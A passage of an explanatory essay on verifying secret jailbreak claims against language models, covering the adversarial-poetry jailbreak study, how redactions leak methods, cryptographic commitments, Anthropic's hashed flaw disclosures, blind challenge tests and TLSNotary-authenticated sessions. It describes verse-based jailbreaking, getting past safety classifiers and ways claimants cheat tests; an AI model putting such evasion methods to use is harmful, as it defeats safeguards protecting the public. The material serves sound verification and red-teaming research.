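The judging raises more serious doubts. Three AI models voted on each answer. Bisconti and colleagues chose models that anyone can download so that others could audit the process, but all three were also among the models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse versions of the 1,200 requests. The researchers counted "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as a success, so an answer could qualify without containing anything useful. They report strong agreement between the judges and five human annotators. They acknowledge that AI judges tend to exaggerate success, yet call their own rates a probable lower bound because their rule was conservative. That claim is hard to accept when mere compliance was enough to count as a success.

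A reader without the poems also can't check whether each one still made the prohibited request. Verse can make a request vague enough that a harmless reading is reasonable, and the researchers accept that some change in meaning is unavoidable. They discarded fewer than 1 percent of the converted requests because they no longer fit their original category of harm, but a poem can stay in its category and still ask for something much milder.

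### The argument for disregarding results nobody can replicate

Someone who finds this unsatisfactory might argue that readers should ignore such papers altogether:

1. A result deserves belief only if independent researchers can check it.
2. Checking a jailbreak result means running the same prompts.
3. Nobody outside the team can run prompts that the team has withheld.
4. Readers should therefore disregard the result.

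Under the first premise, unconfirmed evidence counts as no evidence. But ignoring a paper completely makes sense only if it was just as likely to appear whether or not its result was true. Named researchers who publish detailed tables have more to lose than an anonymous poster does if a test contradicts them, so their paper should change a reader's belief at least a little. The premise is more convincing as a rule about incentives. If researchers get as much credit for papers that can't be checked as for papers that can, careless and dishonest researchers will write more of the uncheckable kind. Journals and employers therefore have good reason to give such papers less credit, but this would not excuse a developer who ignored a warning it could easily test.

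The second premise is too strict, because other researchers can write new prompts and test the general claim. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) took up the idea in another language within weeks and noted that the original had not yet been peer reviewed. Success with new poems would support the view that verse weakens safeguards, but it would not confirm the 62 percent figure. Failure would be hard to interpret, since the new poems might be worse than the originals. Even researchers who had the original prompts might not be able to replicate the result exactly once developers had changed their safeguards.

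The third premise holds only if the team shares the prompts with nobody. It could give them to a few outsiders who agree to keep them secret, much as *ADVERSA* offers its material on request. A replication by these outsiders is most convincing when someone other than the claimant picks them and they are free to publish a negative result. A replication by the claimant's friends, who would have kept quiet about a failure, adds very little.

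The team could also release some of the prompts. FAR.AI did something similar with its leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the technical report includes excerpts from actual jailbreaks and that FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. If the claimant chooses what to release, readers may see only the prompts that work best. A random draw by an outsider avoids this, and even a small draw can be quite revealing. If a claimant says that all 20 of his prompts work but only 12 do, the chance that five drawn at random would all work is about 5 percent.

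Most harmless substitutes test nothing. No model refuses to explain how to bake a cake, so the poem about baking can't succeed or fail as a jailbreak. A useful substitute is a harmless question that the model refuses. Nikolić and colleagues created such questions by making models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology. An outsider can try something similar on a hosted model by instructing it to refuse a harmless subject, but this would test the jailbreak only against that instruction, not against the classifiers that screen questions about weapons.

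### How a redaction can leak the method

Redacting a paper may also protect the public less than intended. The title of the poetry study gives away the central idea, and *Adversarial versification in portuguese* quotes *The Guardian*'s description of the technique as available to "any user capable of writing simple verses". If that is right, withholding the 20 poems does little to protect the public, since attackers can write their own, but it still prevents other researchers from checking the reported rates. The case for secrecy is stronger if the handwritten poems work much better than an amateur's would. The handwritten set's higher average is some evidence that they do, but the two sets covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose.

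Tables that break down success by model and subject are valuable to researchers, but they also show attackers where an attack is most likely to work. A sample prompt has to resemble the real ones to be informative, and the closer the resemblance, the more it reveals about the method. An answer published without its prompt can contain clues to the prompt, because models often repeat the wording of a request or follow its structure. Redaction can also fail when a black box covers text in a document but leaves it available to copy.

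Details can become public later through interviews and press coverage. In May 2026 The Indian Express, carrying a *New York Times* article about the poetry research, printed a line of verse from a prompt about a hidden bomb. None of the 20 poems listed in the paper has that subject, and the article mentions 31 systems where the paper has 25, so the line may come from later tests. One line probably isn't enough to reproduce the attack, but it is more than the researchers had been willing to print. Coverage of Pliny's June claim varied in how much it disclosed. VPNCentral declined to reproduce the harmful outputs, whereas Infobae explained the approach Pliny considered most effective.

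Before publishing, a claimant can check the redacted draft for leaks by asking a skilled colleague who has not seen the method to reconstruct it from the draft. If the colleague succeeds, the draft needs more cuts. A failed attempt offers some reassurance, but attackers will have more time and can combine the paper with anything published later. Delaying publication until developers have fixed the flaw limits the damage if attackers do reconstruct the method.

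## Dated write-ups and cryptographic commitments

A claimant who delays publication may lose credit to someone who publishes first, and may later be unable to prove that he had the jailbreak first. Seventeenth-century astronomers had the same problem, and some dealt with it by publishing anagrams.

In July 1610 Galileo saw what he took to be two small companions, one on either side of Saturn. MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars* describes how he sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others a scrambled sentence so that he could later prove he was first, without yet revealing what he had found. The 37 letters, "smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras", spell a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed that the highest planet is threefold." Later that year he used another anagram to hide his discovery that Venus has phases like the Moon's. Rutgers' *Galileo Galilei's Anagram*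 explains that anyone with a telescope could have beaten him to it while he kept observing.

Bananagrammer (2009), a word-game blog, recounts that Robert Hooke published his law of springs in the 1670s as "ceiiinosssttuv", with its letters in alphabetical order, and explained a few years later that it stood for "Ut tensio, sic vis", or "As the extension, so the force."

These anagrams had to hide the discovery and prevent the author from changing it later, and they did neither very well. Hooke's 14 letters have only about 1.2 billion arrangements, which was plenty in his day but is very few for a modern computer. Galileo's letters fitted more than one sentence. Kepler misread the Saturn anagram, rearranging its 37 letters into a greeting to two moons of Mars, according to Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars*. If someone had then discovered two moons of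 Mars, Galileo could have claimed them with the anagram he had already sent.

Isaac Newton's anagram about calculus has a different weakness, which is that it names a problem he could solve without explaining how he solved it. Its solution says that, given an equation involving changing quantities, one can find their rates of change, and vice versa. The Irish Times' *Discovering methods to cleverly conceal* points out that the letter containing the anagram went through an intermediary, so Newton could have made an inarguable case for being first by describing his method in it.

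### How a commitment scheme works

A commitment scheme does the same job as an anagram, but much more reliably. To commit, the claimant computes a short value c from a message m and a random value r, and publishes only c. To reveal, he publishes m and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives c.

A good scheme has two properties:

- **Hiding.** Before the reveal, c gives outsiders no useful information about m. More exactly, suppose an outsider picks two messages of equal length and the claimant commits to one of them at random. The outsider can't work out which one with a chance noticeably better than half.
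- **Binding.** The claimant can't find a different message m′, with any random value r′, that gives the same c.

A common construction is:

c = H(r || m)

Here || means joining two pieces of data end to end. H is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, compare this value to a fingerprint, because any change to the file produces a completely different value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a value 64 characters long.

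In practice, a claimant would do the following:

1. Put the whole write-up in one file, m, and have a computer generate 32 random bytes, r.
2. Join r and m, hash the result, and publish c along with the name of the hash function.
3. Keep exact copies of r and m somewhere private.
4. Publish both on the opening date, so that readers can join them, hash the result with their own software and compare it with c.

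The values won't match if the claimant has altered even one comma in the meantime, or if a text editor has silently changed the file's line endings. A claimant who loses r can never open the commitment.

The length of the random value r should be fixed in advance, because otherwise the claimant can move the boundary between r and the text m. The web service in CommitProof's *commit reveal scheme* hashes a single string made of the text, a colon and the random value, in that order. Someone could commit to "It works on every model:sometimes" and later reveal "It works on every model" as the text, with "sometimes" as the start of the random value. The hash would still match unless the service restricts what a random value may contain.

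### Why the random value matters

Cryptographers often call r a salt. Without it, anyone who can guess the text can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

Suppose a claimant hashes one sentence that names a model, a technique and a subject, and a rival can list 1,024 possibilities for each. The rival then has 2^30 sentences to test, or about 1.07 billion, which would take about 1.1 seconds on a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second. The same computer could list the arrangements of Hooke's letters almost as quickly, although someone would still have to pick out the one that made sense.

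If the claimant adds 32 random bytes, the rival has to guess those too. There are 2^256 possibilities for every sentence, and testing them at the same speed would take more than 10^60 years.

A write-up with several pages of prompts is hard to guess even without a salt. But a rival may already know most of the text, for example because the prompt is a small change to a published one. A researcher may also want to commit to something very short, such as a verdict or a refusal. If a note is short enough, a rival can recover it from its plain hash by guessing. CW&T's *How to verify a record*, a guide to a registration service, is therefore too optimistic when it says that a plain hash is enough to confirm a note you already know but never enough to recover an unknown one.

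### Proving the date

The value c contains no reliable date, so a claimant could calculate it today and say that he did so last year. Dating the write-up privately doesn't help much, because the file's date comes from the claimant's own computer and he can change it.

A public post is better, provided nobody can edit it afterwards. Stevens and colleagues published a hash on a web page dated November 30, 2007, but they last modified the page on March 24, 2009, so the page alone can't show which hash was on it in 2007. CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, announced the site a week after its launch, in *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007). The announcement is good evidence that the site existed by then, but only a dated copy of the page that included the hash would prove when they committed to it.

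A trusted timestamp provides this kind of record. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed an early version in 1991. The claimant sends a timestamping service only the hash, so the document stays private. The service links each new certificate to earlier ones, so it can't insert a backdated certificate without changing the ones that follow. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes a simpler method, in which an authority signs a statement containing the hash and the time. Readers have to trust the authority to keep its clock accurate and its signing key safe.

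OpenTimestamps relies less on any one organisation. It combines many people's hashes into a single value and records that value on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger whose older entries are extremely expensive to change. CW&T timestamps its records this way and notes that readers can check them with free tools even if its website disappears. The times on Bitcoin entries can be off by an hour or two, which will rarely matter for a jailbreak.

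All of these methods show that the text existed by a certain date. A claimant who also wants to show that a write-up is recent can include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

### Twelve predictions with one hash

In 2007, Stevens and colleagues announced on a web page that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They said they would keep the prediction secret to avoid influencing voters, and published its hash as a commitment. Further down the page, they explained that they had cheated by preparing twelve PDF files with the same hash, each naming a different winner. The ten names they showed included Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey.

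The trick worked because they had chosen MD5, an old hash function still in wide use. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors had shown how to find MD5 collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. Stevens and colleagues improved the attack so that the two files could begin with any content. They added calculated data to each file until the two hash calculations reached the same state, then gave both files the same ending so that the final hashes matched.

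They hid this data in an invisible image inside each PDF. Eight files took seven collisions: four to join the files into pairs, two to join the pairs into groups of four, and one to join the two groups. They later added four more files with four more collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC, so all eleven needed about three weeks at most.

Anyone inspecting one of the PDFs would find a single candidate's name and no sign of the other eleven files. Adding a salt would not have prevented the trick, since the person making the commitment chooses both the salt and the text. The remedy is to use a hash function with no known way to find collisions, such as SHA-256 or SHA-3. Stevens and colleagues expected SHA-1, another common hash function, to fail eventually, and researchers produced a collision for it in 2017.

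### Opening only the lucky guess

Even with a sound hash function, the claimant can publish twelve commitments and open only the one that turns out to be right. The anagrams had this problem too. According to cs4fn, a computer science magazine, astronomers could reveal the solution if they were right and ignore the anagram if they were wrong. Hooke left several of his unsolved.

Suppose someone commits to 20 guesses about how to jailbreak a model that has not come out yet, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If one does, they can open only that commitment on release day and appear to have known about the weakness for months.

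A claimant may also never reveal the file behind his hash, and that file may be blank. If he sets no date for revealing it, the hash should hardly change a reader's belief in the claim, because a bluffer can publish one just as easily as someone with a real jailbreak. A stated date gives the bluffer something to lose, because he will have to either publish a worthless file or publicly miss his own deadline.

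Claimants should keep a public, numbered list of all their commitments, with the date each will be opened, and never remove an entry. Readers can treat an overdue commitment as a failed prediction. The list can't reveal commitments the same person made under other names, so it works best for people and organisations with a reputation under one name.

### What a researcher should commit to

Newton's sentence shows why a summary is not enough. If the committed file contains just the sentence "I have a universal jailbreak for this model", opening it proves only that the claimant had already written it. To be useful, the file needs enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the test.

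| Material to include | What readers can check after the opening |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, including any earlier messages in the conversation | Whether the method is the one the claimant now describes |
| Model version, settings, route of access and dates of testing | Which product the results apply to |
| Test requests and the number of attempts at each | Whether the claimant later dropped or replaced difficult requests |
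| Raw outputs, including refusals | Whether the reported success rate follows from the answers, and how good the answers are |
| Analysis plan, including the rule for judging success | Whether the claimant changed the rule after seeing the results |

The claimant should commit to the test requests and the analysis plan before running the test, then commit to the outputs afterwards. A plan that first appears alongside the results could have been written to suit them. Even two separate commitments don't rule this out completely, since the claimant could run the test in private, choose a favourable plan and then commit to it as if the test hadn't been run.

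### Opening part of a commitment

Some of this material should probably never become public, especially correct answers to questions about weapons. If the claimant hashes everything as one file, readers can't check any of it without seeing all of it. A Merkle tree lets the claimant reveal one file at a time, so readers can check that file without seeing the others.

With four files, m1 to m4, the claimant gives each its own random value and calculates:

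L1 = H(r1 || m1), and likewise L2, L3 and L4

A = H(L1 || L2)

B = H(L3 || L4)

root = H(A || B)

He publishes only the root. To open the third file, he reveals m3, r3, and the hashes L4 and A. A reader uses m3 and r3 to calculate L3, combines it with L4 to get B, and combines A with B to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the third file was part of the original commitment. The reader learns nothing useful about the other three. GLACIS's *Cryptographic Proofs*, documentation for a product that keeps tamper-evident records of AI use, includes a short program for this kind of check.

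Doubling the number of files adds one hash to each opening, so a tree with 1,024 files needs ten per opening. Every file needs its own salt because models often refuse in stock phrases. Without salts, an outsider could hash the most common refusals and look for matches among the hashes the claimant had revealed.

A researcher could use the tree to publish the test requests and analysis plan immediately, release the prompts after a fix, and keep the most dangerous answers secret. He could still show one of those answers privately to an expert, who could confirm that it was part of the original commitment.

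Partial opening also lets the claimant reveal only the best results. nocherry, a draft specification for a commitment service, addresses this by using random numbers, which an outside source publishes after the commitment, to select the items the claimant must open. As with a redacted paper, even a small random draw can be revealing, but it can't detect failures that the claimant left out of the tree.

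The root is the same length whether the tree contains four files or a billion, so a claimant could also hide a huge number of guesses behind what looks like a single commitment. The claimant should state at the start how many files the tree contains and how they are arranged. If someone announces one write-up and later needs 30 hashes to open it, readers should ask what else was in the tree.

### Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed vulnerabilities

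Anthropic made prominent use of commitments on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99 percent of them did not yet have a fix, and publishing them would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lists SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents. These were reports on flaws or programs that demonstrated them, and the targets included web browsers, operating systems, a smartphone's lock screen and cryptography software.

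Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the hashes proved nothing about what was in the files, which "could be empty". The hashes also covered only a very small share of the thousands of flaws, and Anthropic had chosen which ones to include. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized the company's 244-page technical document on the model for giving no count of newly discovered flaws, no list of catalogue numbers and no false-positive rate. The hashes did not answer that criticism, because readers could not inspect the files until Anthropic released them.

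Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maker. The post doesn't give the dates of those reports, so outsiders can't tell when each document is due. The last deadline would have been August 20 if Anthropic had reported every flaw by April 7, but it was still reporting some of them. On July 17 the post still showed all 15 hashes and none of the documents. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has published any since then.

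Some of the flaws may now be public. The April post describes one in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. Anthropic has since published a flaw in one such program, Firecracker, which could be the same flaw. Even if it is, Anthropic would still have to release the exact file it hashed in April to open the commitment.

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a much larger set of hashes on a public dashboard, one for each finding. By November 2, 2026, it had listed 7,349 hashes and revealed dozens of the findings. These hashes are separate from the April commitments and use a version of SHA-3 with a longer output.

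Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies each file's contents, including the affected version of the code, a description of the flaw, steps for reproducing it and a hash of the demonstration program. It also fixes the order of the fields and the spacing, so that everyone who checks a file hashes the same data. Jailbreak researchers could easily copy this format. The listed fields do not include a salt, but the technical descriptions are probably too long to guess in practice.

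Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the list, which makes selective opening easier to notice. It can withdraw an entry before revealing the finding, and readers then see only the hash, the date and a withdrawal note. Some withdrawals are innocent, since editing a finding's details creates a new hash and a new entry. Readers can count the withdrawn entries but can't check why each was withdrawn.

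The dates on the dashboard are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes each "Date committed" from its own records and warns that the date can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. Each snapshot of the dashboard has a checksum that can reveal later changes, but proving when a hash appeared requires a copy that someone outside the company saved or timestamped.

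### Possession, effectiveness and authorship

Opening a commitment proves that someone had a particular text by a particular date. If the text describes a software flaw, readers can often get much stronger evidence by downloading the old version of the program and running the demonstration themselves. They can't do this with a jailbreak for a hosted model once the developer has changed its safeguards. A matching hash doesn't show that the prompts in the file ever worked, and neither do the transcripts or success rate reported there, since a claimant can invent them before committing to the file. A zero-knowledge proof can establish some further facts about a committed text without opening it, but the claimant has to construct that proof separately.

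A commitment also can't show who wrote the text. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a private chat group can commit to it before its inventor does, and so appear to have invented it. Two people may also discover the same technique independently, and the first to commit may not have been the first to discover it.

An impostor could repost a claimant's hash as his own, wait for the claimant to reveal the file, and then point to that file as proof. Claimants can guard against this by including their name in the file before hashing it, so that the revealed file shows whose claim it is.

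## Blind tests and authenticated transcripts

A commitment can contain a jailbreak that never worked. To check whether a secret jailbreak works now, a verifier can set a blind test (also called a challenge test) using requests the claimant has not seen.

### Running a challenge test

The two sides first have to agree on what they are measuring. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a meaningful success rate needs a precise rule for success, a defined range of requests, and a statement of the attacker's resources and constraints. A test that settles all of this could work as follows:

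1. The claimant and the verifier write down the model version, its settings, the route of access, the number of requests, the attempts and time allowed for each, the judge, and the score needed to pass.
2. The claimant publishes a commitment to the method, so that he can't later substitute a different one.
3. The verifier prepares a large pool of prohibited requests in the domain the claim covers and draws the test requests from it at random.
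4. The verifier sends those requests to the model without the jailbreak, to confirm that the safeguards block them.
5. The claimant receives the requests one at a time, runs each through the hidden method and returns the full answer.
6. The judge marks every answer, and counts a late, missing or blocked answer as a failure.
7. The verifier publishes the score, whatever it is.

The random draw prevents cherry-picking. A claimant who has saved four good transcripts from 200 attempts can't use them, because the verifier decides what to ask. A jailbreak that works on only half of the pool has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding on at least 19 of 20 requests.

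The requests must be new to the claimant, so the verifier can use each set only once. Sending them to a hosted model also reveals them to the model's developer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

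OpenAI runs a smaller challenge for biology, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). It asked vetted applicants for one prompt that would get five safety questions answered from a clean chat without triggering moderation, and offered $25,000 for the first success. OpenAI (2026) has since made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward. Asking for a single prompt is sensible because it stops people from inventing a separate trick for each question. However, the five questions are fixed rather than freshly drawn, and OpenAI can read every prompt, so the challenge is not blind.

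### How many successes are enough

A score on 20 requests is only an estimate of the attack success rate across the whole pool, and a mediocre jailbreak may get lucky. A lower confidence bound allows for this. For k successes in n requests, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p that solves:

P(at least k successes in n requests, if each succeeds with probability p) = 0.05

If the true rate were below p, a score this good would occur less than 5 percent of the time. For 19 successes in 20, the equation becomes:

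20p^19(1 − p) + p^20 = 0.05

The solution is about 0.78, so the verifier can reject any true rate below 78 percent. The table applies the same calculation to a claim that the jailbreak works on at least 75 percent of requests.

| Successes in 20 requests | Lower bound on the true rate | Chance of doing this well if the true rate is 75% | Supports a claim of at least 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 0.3% | Yes |
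| 19 | 78% | 2.4% | Yes |
| 18 | 72% | 9.1% | No |
| 17 | 66% | 22.5% | No |

Eighteen out of 20 is a 90 percent success rate, but it doesn't support a claim of 75 percent at this level of confidence. Honest claimants can therefore often fail a short test. Someone whose jailbreak works on 90 percent of the pool would reach the required 19 only about 39 percent of the time. With 60 requests and a pass mark of 51, the same person would pass about 93 percent of the time, while a jailbreak with a true rate of 75 percent would still pass less than 5 percent of the time.

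OpenAI's five questions would support a much weaker claim. Even if OpenAI had drawn them at random, five successes out of five would give a lower bound of only 55 percent on the success rate.

The calculation assumes that the two sides fixed the number of requests beforehand and reported every test. If a claimant whose jailbreak works 75 percent of the time takes the 20-request test with ten different verifiers, he has about a 22 percent chance of passing at least once, and he may report only the pass. A public register of planned tests would expose the omission. The bound also applies only to the pool of requests, so a pool about one narrow subject can't support a claim about all of biology.

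The bound doesn't allow for the judge's errors, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that these may vary with the jailbreak. For example, prompts containing nonsense strings may produce more of the incoherent answers that judges mistake for successes. A verifier who can't see the prompt doesn't know which errors to expect, so an expert should read all 20 answers.

### Harmless and redacted requests

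A blind test on real weapons questions would give the verifier a collection of dangerous answers. Using harmless questions avoids this, but the test only works if the model normally refuses them.

Fable 5's cautious safeguards provide many such questions. When Anthropic launched the model, it said that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI measured 93 percent accuracy when Opus 4.8 could answer in Fable 5's place, but 56 percent when refusals counted as failures.

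A verifier could write new questions of the same kind, confirm that the deployed classifiers block them, and then see whether the jailbreak gets correct answers from Fable 5. This tests the real product, and anyone with the answer key can mark the results.

However, passing might show only that the jailbreak works on requests in the safety margin. The classifiers may be much harder to get past when a request is plainly about a weapon. Anthropic has also said that it wants to narrow these safeguards, so a substitute question that is blocked this month may not be blocked next month.

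The verifier could instead write requests that look dangerous but name an invented substance. The rest of the wording might still trigger a classifier, but these requests have no correct answer, so the test can't measure whether the jailbroken model gives accurate help.

Another option is to keep the real requests and let the claimant black out the quantities and crucial steps in each answer. This keeps the test of the safeguards realistic. The judge can see that the model complied but can't tell whether its instructions would work, and the claimant could black out any mistakes. An expert who reads a few complete answers, chosen at random, can catch some of these errors.

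### Ways to cheat

The claimant may have obtained the text he gives the verifier without any jailbreak. He could write the answers himself or take them from a downloadable model without safeguards. A time limit of a few minutes makes writing 20 expert answers by hand impractical, but it hardly slows down someone copying from another model.

The simplest defence is for the verifier to open an ordinary account, let the claimant use it, and watch the answers arrive. But whoever controls an account can usually read its history, including the prompts, so the verifier would have to promise not to look or ask a trusted third party to hold the account.

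The switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 can also mislead an honest claimant about which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Professional evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Through the API, a flagged request failed unless the user had enabled the fallback. Users can also turn off automatic switching in Anthropic's apps, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation (Anthropic, 2026). A test of Fable 5 should use either the API without the fallback or an app with automatic switching turned off.

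Privileged access is harder to spot. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and offers it to selected organisations. Someone with a Mythos account could get answers of the same quality and style as those expected from a jailbroken Fable 5, and no analysis of the writing could expose them. The verifier needs to know which account produced the answers and what permissions it had. Running the test on an account the verifier controls settles both, and the developer can confirm them.

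Undeclared retries can make a weak jailbreak look excellent. If a jailbreak works 30 percent of the time on each request and the claimant secretly tries ten times, he will get an answer to about 97 percent of requests. In a test of 20 requests, he would get answers to at least 19 about 89 percent of the time, even though the rules allowed only one attempt per request.

The developer's request records would show the extra attempts, but a bill might not. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model produces output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. A verifier who counted attempts from the bill could miss most of the failed ones in a cybersecurity test.

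Claimants may also want to process an answer before handing it over, because some jailbreaks make the model reply in encoded text that could give the method away. If the claimant decodes the reply with another AI model, that model may correct the answer or write a better one. The two sides should agree on a simple decoding program in advance, and the verifier should be able to confirm later that the claimant used it.

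A blind verifier also can't tell whether the claimant used one technique for every request or a new one each time. Twenty improvised prompts would demonstrate his skill, but not a universal jailbreak. The commitment made before the test helps only when someone opens it and compares it with the prompts he sent. The developer can make that comparison from its own records.

A developer's confirmation of the results is unusually strong evidence, because the developer is admitting a flaw in its own product. It can also check the account's permissions, which model answered, the number of attempts and whether the classifiers were running. Silence is much less informative, since the developer may not have looked or may prefer not to comment.

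### How TLSNotary and DECO authenticate a session

A claimant who doesn't want to involve the developer needs another way to show that an answer came from the developer's server. Websites and APIs protect their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in "https". TLS lets users confirm that data came from the server, but not prove it to anyone else.

Once a user and a server are connected, they share the same secret keys. The server uses these keys to authenticate its messages, so the user could use them to forge messages from the server. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) therefore compares a recording of a TLS session that someone ran alone to a screenshot. A witness has to take part while the session is running, so the recording can't be authenticated afterwards.

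TLSNotary, an open-source project supported by the Ethereum Foundation, provides a way for a witness to do so without reading the conversation. It calls the user the prover, and here the prover is the claimant. TLSNotary's *Introduction* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The claimant and the witness connect to the server together. They use multi-party computation, a technique that lets people calculate something jointly without showing each other their inputs, so neither of them holds the complete session keys.
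2. The claimant sends the request and receives the answer. The server handles this as an ordinary connection and needs no new software.
3. The claimant becomes committed to the full exchange and can no longer change it.
4. He reveals the parts he chooses, such as the answer, and keeps the prompt and his account password or access key hidden.
5. The witness checks that the revealed parts match the exchange and that the server's certificate belongs to the right website.

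*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar system. The user, the witness and the server perform a three-way handshake that splits the user's keys, and the user must commit to the data before he is able to forge it. In tests over an ordinary internet connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds, the joint request took 2.52 seconds, and proofs about the hidden data took another 3 to 13 seconds.

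DECO's query template would be particularly useful in a challenge test. The witness writes the public part of a request and leaves a gap for the user's secret, and the user later proves that he filled in the gap and changed nothing else. In the paper's example, the secret is an access key for a stock-price service. For a jailbreak, the template could fix the model name, the settings and the verifier's question, and the gap could hold the secret text. This works only if the jailbreak leaves the question in its original form. If it turns the question into verse or code, the question has to go in the gap too, and the template can guarantee only the model and the settings.

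Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that a user who reveals only part of a response can quote it out of context. A model might write a dangerous paragraph as an example of something it will not help with, or give instructions and then explain that they don't work. DECO can prove that a passage came from the field of a structured response that contains the model's answer, but it can't show whether the rest of the answer changes the passage's meaning. The claimant should therefore reveal the entire answer.

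### Who has to trust the witness

If the verifier acts as the witness, he doesn't have to trust anyone else to know that the session was real. But other people can't rule out that he and the claimant invented the conversation together. To convince the public, the claimant needs a witness the public trusts. TLSNotary calls this witness a notary. The notary signs a statement about the session, and anyone can check the signature later.

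A notary can't read the hidden prompt, so the claimant doesn't have to trust it to keep the secret. But everyone else has to trust the notary not to help fake a session and to keep its signing key safe, and they also have to trust the software. PageSigner, a program that used an old version of the protocol, had a flaw that let users create any proof they liked. Someone discovered the flaw in July 2023, and TLSNotary now warns people not to trust any proof made with PageSigner.

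Using several independent notaries would make collusion much harder. Splitting one session between them is not yet practical, so each would need its own session. The claimant would have to repeat part of the test with every notary, running the prompt again and getting a different answer each time. This is more work, but it also provides more evidence that the jailbreak is reliable.

### Why a genuine answer may not come from a jailbreak

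A TLSNotary or DECO transcript shows that a particular server sent a particular answer. If the prompt is hidden, the transcript doesn't show why the model produced that answer. As with a cropped screenshot, the claimant may have pasted the answer into the hidden prompt and asked the model to repeat it.

An output classifier might block dangerous text even when the model is only repeating it, so getting past the classifier could be a small success. But it would not show that the hosted model provided any of the knowledge. The trick of having the model repeat answers is even easier with harmless substitute questions, because the claimant can easily find the answers.

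Zhang and colleagues note that TLS does not hide a message's length. This gives the verifier some protection. If the hidden prompt is 500 characters and the answer is 5,000, the claimant can't have pasted in the whole answer, though he could have supplied a few crucial facts. A strict limit on prompt length would exclude jailbreaks that need long prompts. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the hidden prompt does not contain the answer.

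The transcript may also come from a privileged account, which the verifier can't rule out because the claimant hides his access key. Anthropic's planned programme for biology researchers would give them Fable 5 itself with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed, so even the model's name might not show whether the account was privileged. The verifier can ask the claimant to send requests without the jailbreak and show that the safeguards block them. The claimant would have to prove that he used the same account for these requests and for the jailbreak.

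A notary doesn't prevent selective reporting either. In a challenge test, the verifier can withhold each request until the joint session has opened and accept only the answer from that session. This leaves the claimant little time to practise on the request elsewhere.

### Trials with commercial models

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tried TLSNotary on commercial AI services in *VET Your Agent*, though for a different purpose. They wanted customers to be able to check that an AI trading agent's decisions came from the model its operator named. They authenticated sessions with models from Anthropic and Mistral, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o through an intermediary called RedPill.

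Notarising a single message added a small delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds to answer a short request directly and about 2.5 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised version took 6.6 seconds, because each request to the model repeats the whole conversation so far.

Size was a bigger restriction, because the public notary they used accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, enough for fewer than 700 English words. Many jailbreaks, especially those that develop over a long conversation, would not fit. Grigor and colleagues also ran their own notary with a limit of 64 kilobytes, or roughly 11,000 words. They acknowledge that their system doesn't stop someone from presenting an old proof as new or showing only favorable proofs. Fresh requests prevent the first problem, provided the verifier can see the new request in the session.

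A transcript of a session through an intermediary such as RedPill shows what the intermediary's server sent, and the intermediary may have used a cheaper model than the one the customer selected. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect this from the text alone. The method measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, and looks for answers that would be surprising under any normal settings. The researchers tested it on 143,955 responses, with the downloadable models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it as the named models.

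The method is of little use for jailbreak claims. Calculating how surprising an answer is requires the model's internal probabilities, which developers of closed models seldom provide in full, and usually the prompt too. The method also needs a batch of answers, because one response isn't enough to detect a service that substitutes another model only some of the time. A claimant should instead connect directly to the developer's server.

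Developers could make notaries unnecessary by signing their models' answers. *AEX* (2026) proposes a signed receipt that ties a specific request to a specific answer, using cryptographic commitments so that the receipt need not reveal either. The receipt would not prove which model ran or rule out a hidden system prompt. Readers would have to trust the developer on both points, which would be reasonable when the transcript embarrasses the developer.

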